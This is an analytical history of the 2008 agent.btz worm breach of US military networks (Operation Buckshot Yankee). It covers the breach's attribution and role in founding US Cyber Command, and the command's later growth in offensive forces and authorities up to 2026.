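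On the afternoon of Friday 24 October, President George W. Bush was at the NSA for a briefing. Richard Schaeffer, the agency's senior official for protecting computer systems, was in the room when an aide handed him a note about the breach. At 4:30 p.m. Schaeffer told the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander. That evening NSA officials briefed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and senior members of Congress.

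The team worked through the night on a remedy. The worm's beacons requested instructions, so the defenders could reply with an order to shut down. By morning they had a plan, but they first had to make sure that it would not disrupt other software, including the programs that commanders in the field used for intelligence and communications. On Saturday afternoon they took a server by truck to a nearby office of DISA, the department's network agency. At 2:30 p.m. they started a program that recognised the beacons and replied to them. The worm on the test server soon went dormant, less than a day after Alexander had heard of it.

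### Fourteen months of cleaning

Removing the worm from the rest of the military's computers took far longer. Technicians had to take each infected machine offline, clean it and reformat its hard drive. Most of this work fell to the Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations, the defensive headquarters under DISA's director. The worm had spread around the world, especially in Iraq and Afghanistan.

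General Kevin Chilton, who had overall charge of network defence as head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers the military had, of what kinds, and how their users had set them up. He later told a conference that he "couldn't get an answer in over a month". *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) gives a figure of 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices. Counting them was also difficult because the services and defence agencies ran their networks separately. Without a list of machines, nobody could be sure that the cleaning was complete, and a single infected computer could put the worm back on any drive plugged into it.

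Strategic Command raised its threat level for information security and, on 14 November, banned removable storage devices from the department's networks. According to Nextgov's sources, the ban covered both SIPRNet and the unclassified network that connects to the internet. One large command told its users to stop using the devices immediately and said technicians would block the ports that night, which required rebooting every workstation. The Army explicitly included external hard drives and digital cameras. The Naval Postgraduate School's list included music players, mobile phones and digital picture frames, and the school told people to leave their computers on so technicians could scan them. In public, a Pentagon spokesman would say only that the department had seen some of a "global virus" on its networks.

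Nakashima calls the ban the operation's most controversial order, because many officers in the field depended on the drives. Shachtman points out that switching off autorun would also have kept the worm from spreading. That would have been less disruptive, but it required changing a setting on every computer in a department that did not know how many it had. The ban applied even to machines that technicians had missed, as the large command's message made clear.

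New infections subsided in early 2009. In a 2010 speech published by U.S. Strategic Command, Chilton said that in February 2009 his staff were "still sweeping up the broken glass". Shachtman writes that the clean-up took nearly 14 months of stop-and-start work. Much of that work probably came after the worm had stopped spreading quickly.

The ban lasted about as long. Garamone's *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans* (2010) reports that Strategic Command allowed limited use of the drives again on 12 February 2010. People could connect only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and only for essential missions. Auditors would check users and drives at random. Units in Afghanistan, Iraq and other active operations came first, and the command prepared small kits for scanning and filtering the drives. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, its deputy commander, thought some organisations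 had managed so well without thumb drives that they might not want them back. The Army kept its ban while it worked out how to meet the conditions, according to Army News Service's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* (2010).

Neowin's *US Air Force bans removeable media* reported that in December 2010 the Air Force again banned removable media on SIPRNet, this time to stop insiders from copying material out. By then, the government had accused an Army intelligence analyst of passing masses of classified files to WikiLeaks. Two years of work against agent.btz had done little about people who deliberately misused drives.

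The clean-up improved some of the routine work that the services had long neglected. The department sped up the rollout of its Host-Based Security System, which helped it detect threats. It also made software updates and security training mandatory. Chilton said that a year earlier commanders had regarded cyberspace as the system administrator's business. Senior officers now followed it themselves, although the field had offered little prestige.

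### The offensive option

Tailored Access Operations, an NSA unit that collects technical intelligence overseas, searched for the worm outside the military's own networks. The unit found new variants and helped defenders prepare for them before they reached military computers. Nakashima reports no objection to this use of cyber espionage in support of defence.

The Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare, the offensive headquarters that Rumsfeld had set up in 2004, wanted to do more and proposed options for neutralising agent.btz on non-military networks, including some in other countries. Nakashima does not describe these options, but they would presumably have meant changing software on computers without their owners' consent. That would usually count as an offensive cyber operation, even if the Americans deleted only the worm.

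Senior officials rejected the proposal because they thought agent.btz looked like espionage, which did not justify such an aggressive response. *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2011) notes that the distinction between espionage and attack matters legally, because each would justify different responses, but that the line is not very clear. It was particularly hard to draw early on with agent.btz, since a worm that can download a program to copy files can also download one to delete them. The officials judged the worm by its apparent purpose and by the fact that it had not destroyed anything.

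Officials also had practical reasons for caution. The worm had infected ordinary computers in many countries, and the NSA had worried about side effects even on software the military ran itself. A mistake on a hospital's or a foreign ministry's computers would have been much harder to explain. The United States also collected intelligence from foreign networks, so it had reason not to treat espionage as grounds for disruption. Officials could hardly have overlooked that motive, though Nakashima's sources do not mention it.

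Five years after the *Information Operations Roadmap* raised the question of third parties' computers, the offensive headquarters had options ready for acting on networks outside the military, but the government still had not agreed on rules for using those options. The rules of engagement that followed in February 2011 confined the military to its own networks unless the president gave special permission.

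### How serious was the breach?

William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the official account in Foreign Affairs in 2010. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code then spread through a network run by Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lynn called this "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever". He would not name the country or say how the government had identified it. Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) adds that he did not say whether the worm had stolen or corrupted any data.

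Lynn's account of the flash drive is more definite than the investigation's findings seem to have been. Over several months, the NSA and the military retrieved thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, but could not identify the one that had started the outbreak. In Nakashima's likely scenario, a soldier, official or contractor used a drive at an internet café in Afghanistan, where infections were most numerous, and then plugged it into a classified machine. In another popular version, someone left an infected drive in the car park of a base. Gostev had heard several such stories and could not say which was accurate. If the café explanation is right, no spy had to go near a base, because the worm was already spreading among ordinary computers.

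Some people who worked on the clean-up doubted that a government was behind agent.btz. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that months of forensic work had not established the origin. Shachtman also pointed out that agent.btz was a variant of an older worm, SillyFDC, which the security company Symantec had placed in its lowest risk category, "very low", in 2007. That rating is poor evidence about the danger in 2008, because Symantec was presumably judging the threat to its ordinary customers rather than to a top-secret intelligence network. It does suggest that a competent organisation should have been able to handle the worm. Lynn more or less accepted this when Shachtman put it to him, agreeing that the worm was not very capable and saying that this showed why the department needed a new approach.

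Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that the worm had reached a master computer or passed secret documents to an enemy, but an officer told Shachtman it was unclear whether any information had got out. The department could not count its computers, so it might well have missed something. Still, a large theft seems unlikely because the classified networks had so few connections to the internet.

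Other intrusions probably did more damage than agent.btz. Lynn wrote in his article that adversaries had taken thousands of files from the networks of the United States, its allies and its contractors, including weapons blueprints and operational plans. His description of agent.btz as the most significant breach makes more sense if he meant which networks the worm reached and how much effort it took to remove. He was also using the article to argue for a new strategy, which gave him a reason to emphasise the danger.

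In a 2010 speech, Chilton called Buckshot Yankee "the Minot incident, if you will, in cyberspace". In the 2007 Minot incident, which involved no enemy, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana before anyone noticed. Chilton's comparison implies that the worst thing about agent.btz was the military's own habits that it exposed.

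### Who wrote it?

American officials suspected Russia's spy service almost from the beginning. Russia called the allegation "groundless" and "irresponsible" in late 2008. Several years later, former officials told Nakashima there was evidence of a Russian role in developing the worm, but they disagreed about what it was. Some thought organised criminals might have written it to collect records for sale, or that someone else had adapted code of Russian origin. Others had no doubt that its makers had aimed it at the Defense Department.

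Later forensic work has strengthened the case against Russian intelligence. It focuses on Turla, security companies' name for a long-running espionage group and its tools. In 2014 Gostev reported that Turla's software and agent.btz gave their log files the same names and encrypted them with the same key. He did not think this proved a common origin, because researchers had published the key in 2008 and anyone could have copied it. The developers of several unrelated spying programs also seem to have studied agent.btz, so imitation was a realistic possibility.

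The Slovak security company ESET (2020) was more confident, treating agent.btz as the first version of ComRAT, a tool for stealing documents that it believes only Turla uses. The developers called the tool Chinch and kept that name in a version still in use in January 2020. That version's targets included two foreign ministries and a national parliament. MITRE's *ComRAT* (2017) describes ComRAT only as a suspected descendant of agent.btz.

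In CISA's *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware* (2023), American and allied agencies attributed the Turla tools to a unit in Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. A footnote lists agent.btz among the names that private researchers have used for this family of programs. This is not a formal finding about the 2008 breach, since the advisory mainly concerns Snake, a different and much more sophisticated program. But it helps answer Shachtman's question of why a spy service would use such a feeble worm. The unit had been using Snake since about 2004, so it could clearly write better software, but a simple worm that travelled on thumb drives could get into places that an intruder working over the internet could not.

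The worm's spread is harder to reconcile with a plan aimed at the Pentagon. In 2011, three years after the breach, Kaspersky's products detected agent.btz on the computers of about 63,000 users in 147 countries. About 24,000 of those users were in Russia, more than in any other country. The Russian share is probably inflated, because Kaspersky has many Russian customers. It also does not rule out a Russian author, who would have had little control over where the worm went next. But Gostev makes a strong point that worms are designed to spread uncontrollably. An intelligence service could have released agent.btz hoping it would eventually reach some classified network, without choosing Central Command in advance. Lynn was probably right that a foreign intelligence agency made the worm, but the evidence that the agency deliberately placed an infected drive at an American base is much weaker.

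## Did Buckshot Yankee cause the founding of US Cyber Command?

Less than three weeks after the NSA reported agent.btz to the Pentagon's leaders, Defense Secretary Robert Gates put one officer in charge of both of the military's network headquarters. Seven months later he ordered them to merge into US Cyber Command. The timing suggests a causal link, but people who credit Buckshot Yankee with creating the command can mean different things. The worm may have given officials the idea of a single command, or made them act sooner on an idea they already had. Or they may have decided for other reasons and later used the worm to explain the command to Congress and the public.

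If the worm gave officials the idea for the command, there should be no sign of a plan before October 2008. If it sped them up, they should already have been discussing a merger, and their decision should have come after the discovery, at a time that is hard to explain without it. If it mainly served as a justification, the strongest claims for its importance should date from after the decision and come from people who wanted support for the command. The last two explanations can both be true, since an incident can hasten a decision and later help justify it.

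### Plans before the worm

Gates worried about intrusions almost from the day he took office in late 2006. *Cyber war, bigger than ever, is here to stay* (Goldstein, 2016) draws on the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of Gates's daily briefings, which listed dozens and sometimes hundreds of attempts to get into military networks. Gates wrote to the Pentagon's deputy general counsel to ask at what point a cyber attack became an act of war.

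The US government spent much of 2008 reorganising its cyber defences. In January President Bush signed a classified directive that expanded the intelligence agencies' power to monitor internet traffic and repel attacks on federal systems. The directive left the Pentagon to plan counterattacks. In February the Pentagon's inspector general warned that critical systems might fail to support forces during a disruptive event. On 28 February, eight months before the NSA found the worm, Strategic Command completed a plan for cyberspace operations, *USSTRATCOM CONPLAN 8039-08* (2008).

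The Air Force was meanwhile preparing to open its own major command for cyberspace late in the year, which would have given one service a strong claim to lead the field. Some people in the other services derided the plan as a power grab, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cyber Menace* (2009). In May, Deputy Secretary of Defense Gordon England wrote that cyberspace did not belong to any one department or component because all of them needed to operate in it. In August, the Air Force's new chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, stopped the transfer of people and units to the planned command. That autumn, the Air Force settled for a smaller formation, the 24th Air Force, which would supply forces to Strategic Command.

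The main alternative to a joint headquarters had collapsed before anyone at the NSA noticed the worm's beacons. England's memo made a joint cyber command easier to argue for, though it did not propose one.

Shachtman wrote in August 2010 that the Pentagon's leaders were already considering a consolidation before November 2008. He gives no source for this, but it's plausible. The military had run network attack and defence together until 2004, so merging them again required no new theory. Warner also writes that Gates came to support the idea in 2008, but doesn't give a month. The idea of a single command was clearly older than the worm, but it's much harder to tell how close Gates was to acting on it.

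### An order after nineteen days

On 12 November 2008, nineteen days after the NSA's first briefing on the worm, Gates signed a memo giving the offensive headquarters at Fort Meade operational control of the defensive one in Arlington, Virginia. The change took effect immediately, according to Inside Defense's *Gates directs realignment of military cyberwarfare shops*. Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the offensive headquarters, now also had authority over the people cleaning up the worm. Matishak (2018) writes in *A decade after Russia hacked the Pentagon, Trump unshackles Cyber Command* that Gates already intended to bring everything together later under a four-star command.

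This timing is the best evidence that the worm sped up the command's creation. The first task force, in 1998, had taken months of bargaining. In 2008 Gates acted within nineteen days, while technicians were still finding infected machines and two days before Strategic Command banned removable drives. The speed also suggests officials had already done some of the thinking, since they were unlikely to design a new chain of command from scratch during an emergency.

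Those nineteen days are only limited evidence that the worm prompted the order, which could have come quickly for other reasons. Both headquarters already belonged to Strategic Command, so putting one under the other was a simple administrative change. The order also came eight days after a presidential election, when officials often try to finish business before a new administration arrives. A draft of the order from before 24 October would show how much the worm changed it, but none seems to be public.

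| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2008 | NSA officials brief the department's leaders on the worm |
| 12 November 2008 | Gates puts the defensive headquarters under the offensive one |
| 23 June 2009 | Gates orders the founding of US Cyber Command |
| October 2009 | The command misses its target date for starting work |
| 15 April 2010 | A Senate committee questions Alexander |
| May 2010 | The command begins operations |
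| 31 October 2010 | The command begins full operations |

In the command's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009), Gates told Strategic Command to establish the new headquarters immediately as a sub-unified command. He planned to recommend that the director of the NSA lead it as a four-star officer, with a three-star deputy. Fort Meade was the "preferred" location. Strategic Command had until 1 September to submit a plan and until October 2010 to bring the command to full capability. It had to dissolve the two existing headquarters before then. The director of DISA would keep his agency but give up his military headquarters.

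The memo also said that if the NSA director's post fell vacant, the deputy commander would take over Cyber Command and the NSA's deputy director would take over the agency until a new director arrived to lead both. Gates evidently regarded them as two organisations that would share a leader but could manage for a while under separate ones.

In his memo, Gates cited the military's growing dependence on cyberspace and a "growing array of cyber threats and vulnerabilities" as reasons for the command, but he did not mention agent.btz. The omission is weak evidence that Buckshot Yankee played no part, because the operation was still secret and the memo went to senior officials across the department. The Washington Times' *New Cybercom* (2009) quoted from a copy two days after Gates signed it.

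In public the Pentagon made the command sound routine. *Gates Establishes New Cyber Subcommand* (Miles, 2009) reported that the Pentagon press secretary, Geoff Morrell, called it an internal reorganisation that brought no new authorities and did not "militarize" cyberspace. The memo supports his claim about authorities, since Gates wrote that it reinforced Strategic Command's responsibilities without expanding them. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military command created to oversee cyberspace*, the department avoided emphasising the offensive mission because it did not want to be seen as militarising cyberspace. Officials trying to avoid attention in 2009 would have had little reason to tell a dramatic story about foreign spies.

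The emergency had little visible effect on Congress. Lynn, who had succeeded England as deputy secretary, said in June 2009 that a sub-unified command needed only Senate confirmation of its commander, not congressional approval, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. The confirmation requirement gave the Senate enough leverage to delay the command. It missed its October target because members of Congress had questions about its mission and privacy, according to Nakashima (2010), in *Pentagon computer-network defense command delayed by congressional concerns*.

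At Alexander's hearing in April 2010, senators asked how the United States would respond to attacks routed through neutral countries or the computers of innocent Americans. The *Information Operations Roadmap* had left much the same question open in 2003. Baldor's *Senators* (2010) reports that the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, thought technology had outpaced policy. According to Route Fifty's *Pick to lead cyber command lays out battle plans* (2010), Alexander said existing legal authorities were enough to start the command but conceded that a lot of cyber policy, law and doctrine was uncharted. Senior members of Congress had heard about the worm on the night of 24 October 2008, but the Senate did not finish its questions until the spring of 2010.

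The command's initial staffing also looks more like a merger than a crash programme. Warner counts just over 500 posts inherited from the two headquarters, while planners expected the new command to need more than 900 by 2012.

### What the witnesses had at stake

Lynn made the strongest claims for the worm's importance. In Foreign Affairs he called Buckshot Yankee "a turning point in U.S. cyberdefense strategy". He went further in an interview that October. Pellerin (2010), in *Lynn*, paraphrases him as saying that the department's focus on cyberdefence began with the 2008 incident. This can't be right, because the department had run a headquarters for network defence since 1998, and Lynn himself referred in the Foreign Affairs article to its "ten years of concerted investment in cyberdefense".

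Lynn probably knew of the November order only second-hand, because England was still deputy secretary in 2008. By the autumn of 2010 Lynn was promoting a new strategy and a command that was about to become fully operational, and a single alarming incident is easier to explain than a decade of reorganisation. But in his article he gave a less dramatic reason for founding the command. The job of protecting cyberspace, he wrote, had outgrown a "loose confederation" of task forces in different places and institutions. The worm illustrated this problem well, though the department itself had created the problem in 2004.

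Alexander told Nakashima in 2011 that the operation was "a great catalyst". He had good reason to play up the worm, since the new command brought him a fourth star and authority over both attack and defence, and Warner names him as an advocate of its creation. Yet "catalyst" is a fairly modest word, because it implies that other causes were already present. This is consistent with Nakashima's own reporting that Buckshot Yankee "bolstered the argument" for the command and gave Alexander a platform to press for using the NSA's foreign intelligence to defend military networks, which others had already advocated.

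Shachtman writes that Buckshot Yankee "turbo-charged" a consolidation already under discussion. His account is useful because he had no stake in the command and doubted much of the official story about the worm. One officer involved in the clean-up called the operation "a seminal event" because it showed that the networks were less protected than people had believed. An embarrassing failure can push an organisation to change as effectively as a sophisticated attack, so we cannot judge how much agent.btz influenced Gates by how dangerous it was.

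Warner gives a different reason for the merger. He says that "modest operational successes" by the two task forces helped to convince Gates in 2008 that one commander could and should lead both, and he does not mention the worm when he explains the decision. As a historian of the command, Warner may prefer a story of foresight, and he writes that the organisation took its shape "more by design than by fortuitous chance". But he may be right about Gates. The successes would explain why Gates thought a merger would work, though not why he took the first step on 12 November. The early response to the worm could even have been one of these successes, since the NSA had a working remedy within a day.

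Official publications also differ. In *Commander Discusses a Decade of DOD Cyber Power*, written for the command's tenth anniversary, Lopez (2020) wrote that Gates saw the intrusion as a warning, and presented the founding as what followed. The command's *CYBER 101*, published two years later, does not mention the worm.

Some critics suspected at the time that officials were exaggerating the threat to gain power. Schneier (2010), in *Threat of "Cyberwar" Has Been Hugely Hyped*, thought that talk of war was helping the military win a struggle over who would run cyber security and how far the government would control civilian networks. He singled out Alexander for hyping the threat at every chance. Schneier wrote in July 2010, after the command had opened but before Lynn's article appeared, so his argument is more about the powers the command might later acquire than about the decision to found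 it. His argument fits Lynn's interview well. Lynn used the worm as a justification and overstated its place in the department's history, but the November order is still evidence because Gates signed it almost two years before the publicity began.

### Why the director of the NSA?

The worm probably influenced the choice of commander more than the decision to create a single command. The dual-hat began in a smaller form in 2004, when the NSA's director also took over the offensive headquarters. In November 2008 Gates extended the director's authority to defence, and in June 2009 he proposed making the arrangement permanent. He could have put DISA's director, or an officer with no agency to run, in charge of both offence and defence.

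Buckshot Yankee probably made the NSA look like the natural choice to officials in November 2008. The agency's staff had found the worm and a remedy for it, while the defensive headquarters was left with the slow work of cleaning infected computers.

Lynn used this experience to argue generally for what he called active defence. The NSA learns from foreign intelligence what intruders are doing, and scanners where military networks meet the internet use that intelligence to block malicious code. He called the link between network defence and signals intelligence one of the most important reasons for creating the command.

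Agent.btz does not illustrate this well, because it arrived on thumb drives and scanners at the internet boundary would not have detected it. It better supports another of Lynn's points, that defenders have to hunt for intruders inside their own networks. But the NSA's team had been doing that since 2006 without a new command. The intelligence argument also predated Buckshot Yankee. Warner quotes the Clinton administration's cybersecurity strategy, which described the NSA as the only organisation able to link data about intrusions to foreign signals intelligence.

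There was also an offensive case for placing the command beside the NSA. Michael Hayden, Alexander's predecessor as director, told Fifth Domain that the agency's surveillance gives it the ability to manipulate or destroy data on foreign systems, but that it lacks the legal authority to do so. A military command next door could supply the authority and use the agency's access. The offensive headquarters was already at Fort Meade, so only the defenders would have to move. This case for Fort Meade would have applied even if the worm had never existed.

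The Air Force also had a working model. Brigadier General Mark Schissler, its director for cyber operations, said the new arrangement resembled the service's 67th Network Warfare Wing, which already had its "main exploiters" and "main defenders" in the same unit.

Some defence specialists thought intelligence officers should not lead a military command. John Wheeler, a former special assistant to the secretary of the Air Force, approved of Alexander but told the Washington Times that the headquarters should not be beside the NSA because "Intel persons are not war fighters". He suggested putting it in Texas, California, Colorado or North Carolina. Edward Timperlake, a former Pentagon official, said the intelligence community had an important role but should not command "all things cyber".

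Wheeler described the dispute as a turf battle between intelligence officers and military commanders, but he was not neutral. He had worked for Michael Wynne, the secretary under whom the Air Force planned its own cyber command. Still, the objection to the dual-hat was reasonable. A commander may want to disable an enemy network that an intelligence agency would rather keep listening to. The dual-hat leaves that decision to one officer, and critics feared that someone who also ran the NSA would usually favour listening.

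In March 2010 the Senate Armed Services Committee held up Cyber Command to ask for more information about the command's relationship with the NSA, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Command hits speed bump* (2010). Alexander said at his hearing that the two organisations would work closely but have separate missions. The senators confirmed him, and the dual-hat arrangement stayed in place.

### Estonia seen from Washington

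In some later accounts, the attacks on Estonia played a large part in the founding of the command. In 2026 Larry Pfeiffer, who spent two decades at the NSA, told WTOP that the attacks had shown that an entire nation could be disrupted. WTOP reports that he regards them as one of the command's defining catalysts. Pfeiffer was well placed to know what intelligence officials were discussing in 2007, but he was speaking nineteen years later, for an anniversary series with a defence contractor as its partner. The article also moves from Estonia to the opening of the command without mentioning agent.btz.

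Estonia has a much smaller part in statements from the time. The most relevant is from General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command and the officer Gates told to set up Cyber Command. By March 2009 he had named the flood of traffic in Estonia as the kind of attack to worry about, because it could slow a system until nobody could use it. But he did not say that this threat called for merging two headquarters. When he spoke about the military's own failings, his example was Buckshot Yankee.

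Gates did not cite Estonia in his founding memo, though doing so would have revealed no secrets. The United States had also shown limited interest in the Tallinn centre, agreeing only to send an observer.

The Estonia attacks were also a weak reason to create Cyber Command, because their targets were mostly civilian. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security led the protection of civilian systems, and the Pentagon insisted that Cyber Command would protect only military networks. An American official who wanted to prevent a similar attack would have had more reason to strengthen Homeland Security. The cyberattacks on Georgia in August 2008 were probably more instructive for the Pentagon, because they accompanied a conventional war.

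The Estonia attacks may still have made senior leaders more willing to take cyber conflict seriously. Such influence leaves few traces in documents, so it can't be ruled out, but there is no good evidence that the attacks changed any American decision about command structure.

### Without the worm

If nobody had carried agent.btz onto a classified network, the two headquarters would have stayed separate for a while, but the reasons for merging them would have remained. The Air Force's plan had failed, Gates was apparently already persuaded, and the incoming administration was working on a new national strategy for cybersecurity. Intrusions were also common enough that another one could have prompted the merger.

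Even without the worm, a single command would therefore probably have opened, perhaps a year or two later. The worm may have brought the opening forward by less than that. Gates acted in November 2008, but the Senate's questions then delayed the command by about seven months.

It is harder to predict who would have led the command without Buckshot Yankee. Alexander would still have been a strong candidate, since he already ran the offensive headquarters and had the NSA's specialists. But his critics would have had a better chance of winning a separate commander or a headquarters away from Fort Meade. The November order gave him authority over both offence and defence during an emergency, and by the following June any other choice would have meant taking defence away from him again. Each of the command's first three leaders, the third being General Paul Nakasone, also ran the NSA.

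## How did US Cyber Command acquire offensive forces, and what did they achieve?

US Cyber Command opened in 2010 with just over 500 posts and rules that confined it almost entirely to the military's own networks. It inherited the planners of the old offensive headquarters, but it needed many more people, as well as permission, before it could attack anyone regularly. Most of those people arrived between 2013 and 2018. The command received broad permission to operate abroad only in 2018, after officials and senators had complained for years that the threat of retaliation was not stopping intruders.

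### The Cyber Mission Force

The armed services began setting up their own cyber headquarters in 2009, and by 2013 about 11,000 people worked for these or for Cyber Command. According to Warner, this workforce had too few people with advanced skills, as General Keith Alexander told Congress in 2012. Warner adds that the services still organised and trained their people in different ways, so it was hard to tell how much of the force was available for a particular operation.

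In late 2012 Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter approved a plan for a Cyber Mission Force of 133 teams with 6,187 posts. The services would recruit and train the teams to a common standard, with 42 defined work roles, and Cyber Command would direct most of their operations. A regional commander could then plan around a cyber team much as he would around a battalion, knowing roughly what it could do. Representative Jim Langevin welcomed the plan but called the manpower cost "enormous".

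| Type of team | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| National Mission Teams | 13 | Counter attackers who threaten the country, especially its critical infrastructure |
| National Support Teams | 8 | Support the National Mission Teams |
| Combat Mission Teams | 27 | Carry out operations for other combatant commands |
| Combat Support Teams | 17 | Support the Combat Mission Teams |
| Cyber Protection Teams | 68 | Defend military networks |

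The 68 protection teams made up just over half of the force's teams. Eighteen worked on national missions, 24 defended the services' networks, and 26 defended the combatant commands and the department's shared networks. Only the 27 Combat Mission Teams existed mainly to attack for other commanders, although the National Mission Teams could also act against intruders abroad. Teams varied in size, so the protection teams may not have held most of the posts. Still, the plan gave defence far more weight than the Air Force's 609th squadron had given it in the 1990s.

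All 133 teams could carry out their basic missions by 2016, and the whole force reached full operational capability in mid-2018. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* says this meant the units had reached their projected full strength, but it puts their personnel at about 5,000, roughly a fifth below the 6,187 posts approved in 2012. The number was 5,094 at the start of 2020. Teams could evidently be rated fully operational with many posts unfilled.

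In 2014 Cyber Command formed the Cyber National Mission Force to run the national teams. A year later it added a headquarters, led by the director of DISA, to defend the department's networks day to day. This partly reversed Gates's reform, because he had taken a similar military headquarters away from DISA's director when he founded Cyber Command. However, the new headquarters reported to the same commander as the offensive forces.

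By 2020 Cyber Command had 1,778 military and civilian staff, plus contractors, and a budget of $596 million. Its second commander, Admiral Michael Rogers, told Congress in 2015 that his predecessors had cut staffing "to the bone" and neglected support functions to get mission teams working as fast as possible.

### Finding and keeping hackers

Approving posts was easier than filling them with people who could break into a well-defended network. According to *Fish Out of Water* (Lospinoso, 2018), almost everything else depended on operators, who gain access to computer systems and control them without the defenders noticing, and tool developers, who write the software that operators use. The command had planned to fill these jobs almost entirely with junior enlisted personnel and civilians. It could not recruit and keep enough of them, so it opened the jobs to junior officers too.

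Many of the best people then left when their obligatory service ended. Retention bonuses never exceeded a few hundred dollars a month, while private companies would pay far more for the same skills. Hackers also had two bosses. One directed their operations, and the other supervised fitness tests and compulsory training and wrote the evaluations that determined promotion. An officer who wanted to advance had to spend a year or two in a post that needed almost no technical skill.

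Few senior officers could have done a hacker's job. The head of the Air Force's cyber component told senators that he was a fighter pilot, not a technologist. The services had wanted pilots and combat officers for the first network defence task force in 1998, so the preference for combat backgrounds had lasted through twenty years of reorganisation. Lospinoso's evidence on retention is mostly personal observation, and the services were telling Congress that they were retaining enough people. But later officials have made similar complaints about the system.

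In April 2026 the command's new head, General Joshua Rudd, reported that its teams met their readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". He conceded in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the Pentagon had not foreseen in 2010 or 2012 how many people it would need to sustain operations. The Pentagon is responding with a reorganisation called CYBERCOM 2.0, which includes three new bodies to manage talent, provide advanced training and develop new methods, according to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary responsible for cyber policy, called the existing way of producing cyber forces too slow and fragmented.

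Service leaders warned their staff that a new incentive scheme would reduce some people's pay. Days before the scheme's launch in October 2026, the Pentagon let the services keep their old schemes for another year, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (2026) reports. Meanwhile, the Army plans to add people by creating a second expeditionary cyber battalion, an exact copy of its 11th Cyber Battalion, according to C4ISRNet's *Watch live* (2026).

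Some members of Congress want to move recruitment and training from the existing services to a separate Cyber Force. Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reports that two Washington think tanks estimated this would cost $10 billion and take at least a year. In June 2026 a Senate committee rejected Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment to create such a service under the Army. Novelly (2026), in *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*, describes the vote as close.

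The committee did advance proposals to examine the command's role and resources, but they depend on the passage of a wider defence bill. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran. The Senate had made no further progress when Congress adjourned at the end of September, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

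Rudd said the command now controlled nearly $4 billion of the department's budget. This is more than six times its 2020 budget, but the figures aren't comparable because the newer one covers money the command controls under special budget powers from Congress. Much of the apparent growth probably reflects control moving from the services to Cyber Command.

### Permission to leave the network

After the dispute over agent.btz, the February 2011 rules of engagement confined the military to its own networks unless the president made an exception. Warner writes that until 2018 the command defended those networks under Operation Gladiator Phoenix, which Gates endorsed in early 2011. The operation was probably part of the same set of orders as the rules.

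The Defense Department's first unified cyber strategy, published in July 2011, emphasised defence over retaliation. Parrish (2011), in *Cyber Strategy's Thrust is Defensive*, reports that William Lynn argued retaliation was ineffective because the source of an attack was hard to trace. Lynn had just disclosed that intruders had taken 24,000 files from a defence company in March. He said Cyber Command had a full range of capabilities, but the department would concentrate on stronger defences that made attacks less rewarding.

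In October 2012 President Barack Obama approved Presidential Policy Directive 20, which set secret rules for operations outside American networks. It went further than the 2011 rules by allowing offensive cyber operations, but officials from several agencies had to review these operations first. In a public summary, the White House said the government would take "the least action necessary to mitigate threats" and would prefer network defence and law enforcement.

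According to Valeriano and Jensen's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), officials conducting the review had to ask whether a conventional operation would work better and whether a cyber operation would expose access that spies were using. They also had to keep the effects limited and non-lethal, and consider whether those effects might spread to partner countries or American citizens.

Obama issued the directive after Congress had failed to provide guidance. The safeguards were meant to avoid escalation, and the concern about spillover was reasonable, since an operation against a hostile group may have to pass through a server in a friendly country. But the directive gave every agency involved a chance to object or delay. The same month, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor", even though the administration was making its own forces move carefully.

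This became harder to defend as intrusions continued. In September 2015 Rogers told senators that Russian and Chinese intruders had tried to establish a lasting presence in American systems, and had sometimes succeeded. John McCain, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that adversaries considered the American response "timid and ineffectual". McCain and Rogers still mostly wanted stronger deterrence, meaning a more credible threat of punishment. By 2016 Rogers was also talking about options to stop a conflict before it began.

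### The changes of 2018

The government made four changes between March and September 2018, and each addressed a different complaint.

Officials had discussed moving Cyber Command out from under Strategic Command since 2012, and Congress ordered the change in the defence act for fiscal 2017. Cyber Command became a full combatant command on 4 May 2018, and General Paul Nakasone took over from Rogers the same day. The change removed a layer of approval and gave the commander more control over staffing, but it did not authorise any operations.

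After its elevation, Cyber Command still shared a leader with the NSA. In 2016 Carter, by then Secretary of Defense, and the Director of National Intelligence had recommended separating the two jobs. Obama agreed, saying that each organisation needed its own full-time leader. Rogers thought Cyber Command was not ready, and McCain publicly opposed a hurried split. James Mattis, Carter's successor, never decided the matter. Rudd still held both jobs in 2026 and argued that this let him act faster.

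The defence act of August 2018 confirmed that a secret cyber operation outside a war zone could qualify as "traditional military activity". American law exempts such activity from the special presidential approval and reporting to Congress required for covert action, but it had been unclear whether the exemption covered these operations. The act also let the president order Cyber Command to disrupt Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them was conducting a sustained campaign of attacks, including attempts to influence elections.

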